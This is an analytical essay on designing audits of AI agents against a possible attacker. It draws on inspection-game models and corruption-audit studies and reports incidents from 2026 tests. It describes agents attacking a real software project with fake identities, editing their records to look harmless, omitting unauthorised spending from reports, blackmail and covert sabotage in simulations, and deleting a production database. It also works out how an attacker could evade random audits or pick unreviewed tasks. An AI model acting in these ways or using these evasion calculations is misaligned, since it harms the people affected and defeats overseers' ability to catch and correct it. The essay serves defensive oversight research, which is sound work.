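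A company can also create its own conversion time by delaying when certain acts take effect. Suppose reviewers need two days to find and cancel a bad change to access rights. If every such change takes effect three days after the AI requests it, reviewers can cancel the bad changes they recognise before those take effect, even at k = 1. The wait doesn't stop harmful changes they fail to recognise, and it delays every honest change by three days.

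## How audited people and AI systems behave

The models so far assume an attacker that calculates its best rate and keeps to it. They predict that in simultaneous play, where neither side knows the other's plan, an attacker that gains only from its last success acts at a rate of k/N whatever the audit budget. Under inspector leadership, where the auditor announces a plan and has to keep to it, they predict that the attacker complies as long as audits still threaten it.

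The best evidence about people comes from studies of corrupt officials, because governments have raised audit rates at random and researchers have measured the results. But an official keeps what he steals, so he gains from every successful theft. In that version of the inspection game, more audits lower the attack rate even in simultaneous play. So even if theft falls after extra audits, the k/N rule may still hold for someone who gains nothing until the end.

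Field experiments also leave out the auditor's reactions. In *Inspection and crime prevention*, Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) give an example in which a violator gains 2 units if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does. The inspector loses 2 units from a missed violation, gains 1 from a catch and loses 1 by inspecting an honest person. In equilibrium, people violate 25% of the time and the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time. If the penalty rises from 1 unit to 4, inspections fall to one-third and violations stay at 25%, because the inspector inspects less until violating is as attractive as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about crime and policing. An experiment that fixes the audit rate shows only how people behave when auditors can't reduce inspections in response.

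### Road builders in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with about $8,800 of public money. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villagers learned before construction that the national audit agency would certainly check their project, while elsewhere the chance was about 4%. Engineers later dug holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about wages and local prices. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent.

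In the villages without the announcement, 27.7% of the spending on the main items in the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audited villages. Olken puts the reduction across his measures at about eight percentage points, or 30%, although one calculation for the roads alone gives only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made, because the effect was about the same in villages that they visited only after the engineers had finished measuring.

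Theft fell, as predicted for announced audits, but by surprisingly little: less than a third, when the chance of an audit rose 25-fold. One reason is that auditors rarely found proof of theft. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as improper tendering (38%) or missing receipts (17%). So q rose to 1 while d, the recognition rate, stayed well below 1. Another reason is that punishment was weak. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

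Officials also cheated where checking was difficult. They reported prices accurately, since anyone can look those up, and inflated the quantities instead. Auditors didn't examine who got the jobs, and relatives of local officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. For relatives of the project head, the difference was 14 points. These are large effects, since only 30% of households had such work. Olken doubts that project heads who expected an audit were just hiring workers they could trust, because audits had no similar effect for villagers with many social ties, but he doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

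### Random audits in Brazil

Brazil's federal audit office has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. In May 2009 it told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of audit from about 5% to 25%. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found that the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about ten percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 points.

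The same increase in audit risk had no measurable effect on health services, even though patients often found clinics closed or doctors absent. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to what happens after detection. An official who rigs a purchase leaves documents behind and risks prison, while health workers who stay at home could at most lose their job and can dispute the patients' complaints. Extra audits didn't affect a cash transfer programme either, but its recipients were mostly following the rules already, perhaps because neighbours can see roughly what a family earns and how many children it has.

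Within procurement, corruption fell mostly in purchases where officials could restrict who competed. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and it didn't fall. Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that officials moved their corruption to money that federal auditors don't check, or postponed it until the extra risk of an audit had passed.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used the same lotteries to compare municipalities that had been audited before with municipalities facing their first audit. Both groups were equally likely to be audited in future, so a mayor who knew the odds had no reason to respond to an earlier audit. Yet corruption was 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. In places with local media, an audit of a neighbouring municipality lowered corruption by 7.5%.

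Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors don't know the real audit risk and estimate it from their own and others' experience. In their model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the reduction in corruption, much more than fear of losing an election. They tested whether audits had merely taught mayors to hide corruption better and found no support for that. Their simulations suggest that raising the audit probability by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. The results from the Indonesian villages suggest that corruption can't keep falling this fast as the audit probability rises.

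People who copy whoever seems to be doing better may never settle at an equilibrium rate of violation. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model of such a population, the number of violators at a fixed inspection rate grows if violators do better than people who comply, and shrinks if they do worse. The tipping point in their example is an inspection rate of two-thirds. Real people have responded more gradually, presumably because they differ in their opportunities and fears.

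Some people hardly respond to audits. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* studied how Brazil's audits affected bureaucrats, who can face severe legal penalties. It found that in the short run the audits improved only managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

Puerto Rico has audited its municipalities on a timetable that mayors can predict. According to research that Zamboni and Litschig summarise, audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run, compared with audits just after one. The difference had disappeared by the next round of audits. This resembles the pattern under inspector leadership.

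Announced audits reduce violations if detection leads to punishment. These studies do not test the prediction that the attack rate stays at k/N when the budget changes. A test would need inspectors who are free to react and violators who gain only from the last of several successes, which a laboratory game could arrange.

### How often AI systems have overstepped

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test of hacking ability 122 times with seven AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

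The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The actions began on 25 July. An alarm went off on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The response delay L was therefore up to three days, and almost all of it passed before anyone noticed.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

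Simulations designed to provoke misbehaviour produce much higher rates. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) describes one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. In an older simulation, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs, a rate that doesn't describe everyday use. The researchers who ran the newer tests warn that 20 runs in scenarios chosen to expose failures can't support a general safety ranking.

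Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. Anthropic found no other incident as serious.

| Where the count comes from | Runs or transcripts | Runs or incidents with unsanctioned acts | Frequency |
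|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blackmail, Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| Simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| UK hacking test, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| UK hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| UK hacking test, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's wide search, transcripts reviewed by Claude | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Anthropic's wide search, all transcripts | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

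Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no chance to break into anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents, a rate of one in 47,000 transcripts. This is a better estimate of the rate per opportunity and is more than 2,000 times the rate for all transcripts. The estimate still counts only serious break-ins. Exame mentions a milder case on a real website, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

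Recent counts are probably too low because incidents take time to discover. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including one with an incident from January. The Tom's Guide article *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that an OpenAI agent spent someone else's test currency without permission on 26 June and left the source of the funds out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this 91 days later.

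### Attempts that come in clusters

The race model treats attempts as independent, but the 19 actions in the UK test were not. AISI reports that they "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had fallen at random across its 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only nine did.

An attacker is harder to catch with a small sample if it clusters its actions in fewer runs. Suppose reviewers read 5% of runs in full and recognise every unsanctioned action. They have a 58% chance of finding at least one of 17 actions that occur in separate runs, but only a 37% chance if the same 17 actions are clustered in nine runs. But a reviewer who opens one of those nine may find a series of actions, which is much harder to dismiss as a mistake.

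Anthropic's experiments suggest why the actions cluster. When its researchers replayed the attack on the software project from just before it began, Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays. When they first edited the model's notes to warn that it might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. According to Infobae, Anthropic calls this "momentum" because the model became convinced by its own progress notes that its approach was sound.

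A single attack rate does not describe an agent that may complete many tasks without a harmful act but, after the first one, is almost certain to commit another. This persistence suits an attack that needs several consecutive harmful steps, and it means that intervention works best before the first step.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. The 43 runs of Mythos 5 therefore provide less information than 43 independent trials would, and the uncertainty range for its rate should be wider than 11% to 35%.

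Clustered errors also weaken the pooled test. If honest errors come in groups of four and reviewers audit whole runs, the standard deviation of the error count doubles, so an attacker can hide twice as many harmful acts under the square-root formula.

### Differences between an AI and a corrupt official

Unlike a mayor, who remembers what he has already stolen, an AI deployment may consist of thousands of copies that start each task with no record of what the others have done. These copies can't follow the equilibrium strategy exactly, because it depends on how many successes are still needed. Each copy can only attack with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 per task, then over 10,000 tasks there is a 37% chance that no copy attacks and a 26% chance that two or more do.

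To be reasonably sure of making enough attempts, the copies have to aim for more than they need. The table shows the average number of attempts that gives them a 95% chance of making at least k, assuming attacks are rare and every attempt succeeds. These figures are derived from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events.

| k | Average attempts needed | Surplus over k |
|---|---|---|
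| 1 | 3 | 200% |
| 20 | 28 | 39% |
| 200 | 224 | 12% |

The lack of shared memory therefore especially handicaps an AI that needs only one success, because it triples the number of acts auditors might catch. Each copy would also have to keep its attack rate very low on purpose, and it is unclear how reliably current models can do that. But copies may find ways to communicate, as the agents in the UK test did through GitHub and those in the Hugging Face incident through a message board.

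It is much less clear how an AI responds to penalties than how officials do. Mayors feared prosecution, but an AI might or might not try to avoid retraining. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall when the researchers told the model its target was a real person.

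This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a warning cut the rate from 83% to 13%. Timing may explain the difference. The British researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, and by then it may have been inclined to continue. Models also differ. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays.

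All these warnings were about harm to other people. They didn't change the model's chance of being caught or what would happen to it afterwards, so they provide little evidence about deterrence. Random audits cap an AI's chance of winning, and auditors can rely on that cap even if they don't know whether the AI fears detection.

A mayor who is caught may become more careful, or voters may replace him, but other mayors will change only if they learn from his example. A company, however, can retrain or replace every copy of an AI at once. If this removes the harmful behaviour, one catch ends the contest, as the race model assumes.

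It is hard to tell whether this has worked. Several Claude models released after Opus 4 never attempted blackmail in the original simulation, but Anthropic cautioned that they might have known about the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the British institute similarly disagree on whether newer models behaved better in the case of the attack on the software project because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised it, their low rates in the test are a poor guide to how they will behave in ordinary use.

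### No evidence of an optimised rate

The observed misbehaviour doesn't show that any AI has chosen an attack rate to maximise its chance of causing a catastrophe. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set them, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wasn't pursuing goals of its own. The agents weren't working towards a catastrophe, so there was no required number of successes, k, from which to calculate a rate. The 21% reflects a difficult and sometimes faulty task, open internet access and missing filters. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

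Mythos 5 also acted unlike a patient attacker. It argued with the maintainer in public, and it hid its traffic with an anonymity network, which set off the alarm. It did make some effort at concealment. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and it considered using a new identity.

A more capable system with a harmful goal might behave very differently, and that behaviour could easily not show up in these records. If an AI needed one success in 10,000 tasks and so attacked at a rate of 0.01%, 122 runs would contain no attempt 98.8% of the time. Anthropic's wide search is a stronger test, because the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would contain about 920 attempts at that rate. Claude would probably have found several even if it recognised only one in a hundred. But an AI that needed a single success in all 9.2 million would have to attack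 only about once, and Claude might well miss an act that another copy of Claude had chosen because it looked harmless.

Incident reports contain only what somebody noticed. Olken could measure the theft that auditors missed because his engineers dug up the roads, and about a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. Nobody has a comparable independent measurement of what AI systems do unnoticed.

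## One audit budget against an unknown number of successes

A company has to divide its audits before it knows what kind of attack it faces, or whether it faces one, so it has to guess. The deployment from the earlier examples shows how much the guess matters. It has N = 10,000 tasks, reviewers can do B = 200 audits, and they recognise a harmful act they audit with probability d = 0.8.

### The same 200 audits against three attacks

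Suppose first that reviewers pick 200 tasks at random and audit them after execution, so that c is 0.016. By the race formula for late review, an attacker that needs one success, and succeeds half the time, wins with probability

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.016) = 0.98.

If the attacker needs 200 successes, and each act is conclusive evidence once someone audits it, the same formula with g = 0.9685 gives

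0.9685^199 × 0.98 = 0.0017.

A ten-step chain whose steps never fail by themselves stays undetected to the end with probability 0.984^10, or 0.85.

Now suppose that 200 of the tasks are dangerous, meaning that one harmful act on any of them would be enough for a catastrophe. If reviewers spend the whole budget on these tasks and finish each review before execution, c rises to 0.8 and u falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The chance of winning at k = 1 drops from 0.98 to

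0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11.

This only works if the list of dangerous tasks is complete. If reviewers overlook one, the AI can try that one first. It succeeds half the time, and after an unnoticed failure it still has its 0.11 chance on the other dangerous tasks, so its overall chance of success is 0.56. Meanwhile, an AI that needs 200 small successes can make its 400 or so attempts among the other 9,800 tasks, which nobody reviews.

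Reviewing an unavoidable step that occurs on only 200 tasks cuts the chain attack's chance of success from 0.85 to 0.20. It doesn't help against the other two attacks unless the same tasks are also the dangerous ones for those attacks.

One compromise is to split the budget into 100 random audits and 100 reviews of dangerous tasks. The random audits still work well against an attacker that needs 200 conclusive acts. With c at 0.008, its chance of success is 0.04, which is 24 times higher than before but still small. The reviews add almost no protection if the AI can tell which dangerous tasks they cover, because it will attack through the others. Its chance of success at k = 1 is then 0.99, slightly higher than if all the audits had been random.

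The attacker does worse when it can't see which tasks will be audited. The attacker that Korzhyk and colleagues describe knows how likely the defender is to guard each target but not which ones will be guarded on a given day. If reviewers similarly draw 100 of the 200 dangerous tasks at random and the AI can't see the draw, c is 0.4 on every dangerous task, and its chance falls to 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.

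| How the company uses 200 audits | One success | 200 conclusive acts | Ten-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random, after execution | 0.98 | 0.0017 | 0.85 |
| All on the dangerous tasks, before execution | 0.11 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| All on the chain's unavoidable step | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | 0.20 |
| Half at random, half on dangerous tasks that the AI can identify | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
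| Half at random, half on dangerous tasks drawn in secret | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Splitting the audit budget weakens detection more when harmful acts look like honest mistakes. With an honest error rate of 1%, reviewers expect two errors in 200 random audits. Under the pooled test used earlier, they investigate if they find at least seven. An attacker that makes 400 attempts adds an average of 6.4 errors to those audits and escapes investigation 27% of the time. With 100 random audits, reviewers expect one error and investigate if they find at least five, so the same attacker escapes 59% of the time.

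The next table shows what each case requires. The attack rates assume that an unstopped attempt succeeds half the time, except in the chain, where every step succeeds.

| Case | Attack rate | Favoured audit | How the wrong audit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 0.02%, or about two attempts, both on dangerous tasks | Review of every dangerous task before execution | Random audits leave the attacker a 98% chance |
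| Many successes | 4%, or about 400 attempts, spread over ordinary work | Random audits of all the work, with a pooled test if single findings prove nothing | Reviews of dangerous tasks alone find none of the 400 |
| Unbroken chain | 0.1%, or ten steps, probably close together | Review of a step the attacker can't avoid | Random audits leave the attacker an 85% chance |

### Why k matters here and not in the inspection game

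In the inspection game, the auditor did not need to know k, but only because all opportunities were alike. If all 10,000 tasks served the attacker equally well, auditing tasks at random would be the best plan at every k. When 200 tasks offer the attacker something the other 9,800 don't, k determines where the attacker will act, and therefore where audits are useful.

The result also requires any penalties to be proportional to gains. *Recursive Inspection Games* reports that Michael Maschler asked in 1991 whether, in games without this property, the solution for a fully informed inspector could help solve the game for an uninformed one. Von Stengel still listed this question as future work in 2016.

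The number of dangerous tasks matters as much as the number of audits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. If 0.8% of tasks were dangerous, the deployment would contain 80 dangerous tasks. Reviewers could check all 80 in advance and still do 120 random audits, which would hold the attacker to 0.11 at k = 1 and to 0.02 at k = 200.

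But a task can contain many tool calls. If every task takes 50 and each call has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks contain at least one irreversible action, far too many for 200 reviews. Reviewers therefore save a lot of work by checking the irreversible action instead of the whole task, as long as they can recognise harm from the action alone. Irreversibility is also only a rough proxy for danger, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic could see only part of what its customers' systems did.

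### Weighing the possible values of k

Suppose reviewers believe that k is either 1 or 200. They could give each value a probability and choose the plan with the lowest average risk. *Scalable and Optimal Security Allocation in Networks against Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2024) takes this approach for a defender who doesn't know how many points in a network an attacker will control. For each possible number, the defender works out the worst damage the attacker could do and weights it by that number's probability, which comes from a risk assessment. *Incorporating attack-type uncertainty into network protection* does something similar for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's purpose, which might be to cause the most damage possible or to take over machines for later use.

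The other approach is to choose the plan whose worst result is least bad. The table compares the two approaches, assuming reviewers secretly draw which dangerous tasks to review and assign the remaining audits at random.

| Plan | Reviews of dangerous tasks | Random audits | Attacker's chance at k = 1 | Attacker's chance at k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk if k = 1 is 90% likely | 190 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
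| Lowest average risk if both are equally likely | 130 | 70 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Least bad worst case | 155 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The best plan gives the k = 1 case a larger share of the audits than its probability. That case gets 95% of the audits when reviewers consider it 90% likely and 65% when they consider it 50% likely, because the first few dozen random audits provide most of the protection against an attacker that needs 200 successes.

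If the 90% figure is right, the average risk is 19.5% under the first plan and 23.5% under the worst-case plan. But the 90% figure assumes that k is a fact about the world that reviewers don't know. That may be true of, say, the number of faked results needed to mislead a research field, though it is false if the AI can choose between a single decisive act and a slow campaign. Under the first plan, such an AI would choose the campaign and win 73% of the time, while the company believed its risk was below 20%.

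Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods borrowed from engineering can mislead because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, might respond to a risk assessment. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who understands the ranking makes it wrong by picking the third, because the defender will have prepared for the first two and the last two are unlikely to work.

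Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox describe a choice between attack A, with a 0.3 probability of success, and attack B, with a 0.6 probability. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded undefended. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better option, and defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average.

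But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A the 40% of the time it won't. Defending against both then saves 576,000 lives on average, with 0.6 × 800,000 from stopping B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 from stopping A. An AI that can test which logs anyone reads has the same kind of advantage over the people who set its audit plan.

Brown and Cox also point out that the chance that an attempted attack succeeds depends on the attacker's patience, so average coverage is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker that can wait.

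They recommend planning for the worst case within a range of plausible probabilities. One difficulty is that the worst case depends on the defender's plan, so it has to be worked out separately for each plan. *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* (2021) has the defender prepare for the most powerful attacker, one that attacks every part of the network at once. For audits, the most worrying attacker is arguably the one that needs only one success, but a company that prepared only for that attacker would use all 200 audits on dangerous tasks and lose almost every time to an attacker that needed 200 successes.

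A worst-case plan also gets weaker as the list of possible attacks grows. If the company also guards against the ten-step chain, whose unavoidable step occurs on 200 further tasks, its best worst-case plan is about 72 reviews of dangerous tasks, 19 random audits and 109 reviews of the unavoidable step. Each attacker then has up to a 56% chance of success, compared with 24% before. If the chain was never a realistic threat, guarding against it has more than doubled the company's risk from the other two attacks. If reviewers had good reason to think that k = 200 was only 1% likely and that the AI couldn't choose it, they could put all their audits on dangerous tasks and cut the average risk from 23% to 12%.

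*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) explains that a defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good when the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary. Dividing resources in proportion to risk, which the paper describes as common practice, is wrong in both cases. An AI's honest mistakes happen by chance, so an audit plan that is good at finding them may be bad at finding attacks.

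Reviewers may not know whether they face an adversary that chooses the weakest point. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, modeled this situation because most earlier models had assumed fully strategic attackers. We can apply their idea to the two values of k. Suppose that with some probability the AI picks whichever route is easier, and that otherwise k = 1 is 90% likely. The worst-case plan of 155 and 45 then gives the lowest average risk once that probability exceeds about 21%, so it can make sense to plan for an AI that adapts even when reviewers think it probably won't.

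*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) shows that extra resources at one location make an attack at the others more likely, and that a defender can use this to influence where the attack comes. A paper with the same main title, by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), finds that the defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, and that central control of the budget works better than local control. The advantage of central control is a reason for an AI company not to have a security team guard dangerous tasks while a quality team separately samples ordinary work. The company may also have reason to leave the slow route a little more open than the fast one, because a campaign of 400 acts gives people more time to notice something that no audit covered.

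### Making a catastrophe take more successes

The company has some control over k, the number of successes needed for a catastrophe. It can require a second approval, make actions reversible or grant permissions in stages, so that an act that was once enough on its own no longer is.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, show why this could discourage an attacker. Their attacker wins by taking down any one of several systems. Some systems fail if a single target falls, and others fail only if all n of their targets do. The more fragile kind adds one unit to the defender's exposure for each of its targets, while the redundant kind adds only 1/n in total. If the defender is strong enough, the probability of an attack is

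exposure × (value of winning to the attacker)/(value of winning to the defender).

Suppose the defender values its systems at six times what the attacker would gain, and has three systems that one bad approval can bring down. Exposure is 3, so the attacker attacks half the time. If each system takes two bad approvals to bring down, exposure falls to 1.5 and the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. To attack a redundant system, the attacker has to commit force to every target in it, while the defender commits force to at most one, and the attacker can't predict which one. The model assumes that whoever commits more force to a target always wins it, so it poorly describes an audit that misses things at random.

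Extra steps give much less protection if nobody adds reviewers. Suppose the company turns each of its 200 dangerous tasks into a procedure of three tasks, and the attacker has to succeed at all three but can repeat a step that fails unnoticed. Reviewing all 600 tasks before execution would cut the attacker's chance of winning from 0.11 to 0.11³, or 0.0014, but takes three times as many reviews. If reviewers secretly spread the original 200 reviews over the 600 tasks, c is only 0.27 on each and the attacker's chance rises to 0.19, higher than before the change. Reviewing the same step of every procedure brings it back to 0.11, but then the other two steps only add delay.

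Extra steps can still help the defender on a fixed audit budget, because the attacker may fail at one of them and because a late audit can stop an attack that still has a step left.

A second approval also helps only if the approver actually checks the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If two such people had to approve every command, and their mistakes were independent, about three-quarters of the dangerous ones would still get through.

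An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review would have helped very little, since the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If human and automated errors were unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Together the two checks would have missed 10.4% of dangerous commands, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone.

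Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers knew it was a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. The commands also weren't chosen to deceive the classifier. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, 7% of attacks built to find the classifier's weaknesses got past it even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

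The falling refusal rate suggests that companies should ask for approvals rarely. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, though many of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger. Asking rarely also saves labour. If a proper second approval takes 15 minutes, checking 80 irreversible actions takes 20 hours, while checking all 10,000 tasks takes 2,500 hours. Interruptions also slow users down. Among business customers who adopted the automated check, users who let it replace approval requests completed about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have been quicker to make the switch.

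Even a well-designed series of steps can be reduced to just one. In 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took one command and nine seconds.

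A company should lose data permanently only if it loses both the database and its backups, but PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, kept both on the same volume, so one deletion removed them. The agent had found the access token it used in a file unrelated to its task. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the founder had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The shared volume and the all-purpose token reduced k to one, even though the loss nominally required several separate failures. The agent seems to have been careless rather than hostile, and Railway later recovered the data.

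A small chance of such a shortcut can undo most of the benefit of extra approvals. Suppose two independent approvals each stop 80% of harmful acts, so that 4% get through. If one arrangement in 20 has a credential that bypasses both, the average share that gets through rises to 0.95 × 4% + 5%, or 8.8%. An AI that can look for the credential will succeed much more often than that. A company should therefore check what each token can do, and whether the same account can both request and approve a change, before it counts on a high k.

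Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, but deletions commanded directly by software took effect immediately. In response, Railway extended the 48-hour undo period to those deletions too. The founder of PocketOS had noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time to undo it. The undo period protects against an attacker only if the attacker's credentials can't also shorten it.

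Reversibility helps most when k is already large. Suppose a catastrophe takes 200 successes and the company finds a way to undo half the damage from every harmful act, including acts nobody has recognised as harmful. For example, it might repeat every experiment with a second team, so a faked result carries half as much weight. The attacker now needs 400 successes. Under 200 random audits, its chance falls from 0.0017 to about three in a million if its acts are conclusive evidence. If they look like honest mistakes, its chance of escaping investigation falls from 27% to about 1%. Under the same audits, doubling k from one to two lowers the attacker's chance only from 98% to 95%.

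Staged permissions instead reduce the number of dangerous tasks the AI does. If the company gives 120 of its 200 dangerous tasks to people and leaves the AI the other 80, it can review those 80 in advance and use its remaining 120 audits at random. The drawback is that people have to do the 120 tasks. The company may plan to hand those tasks to the AI after some months without an incident, but it will have learned little from those months about an AI that needs only one success.
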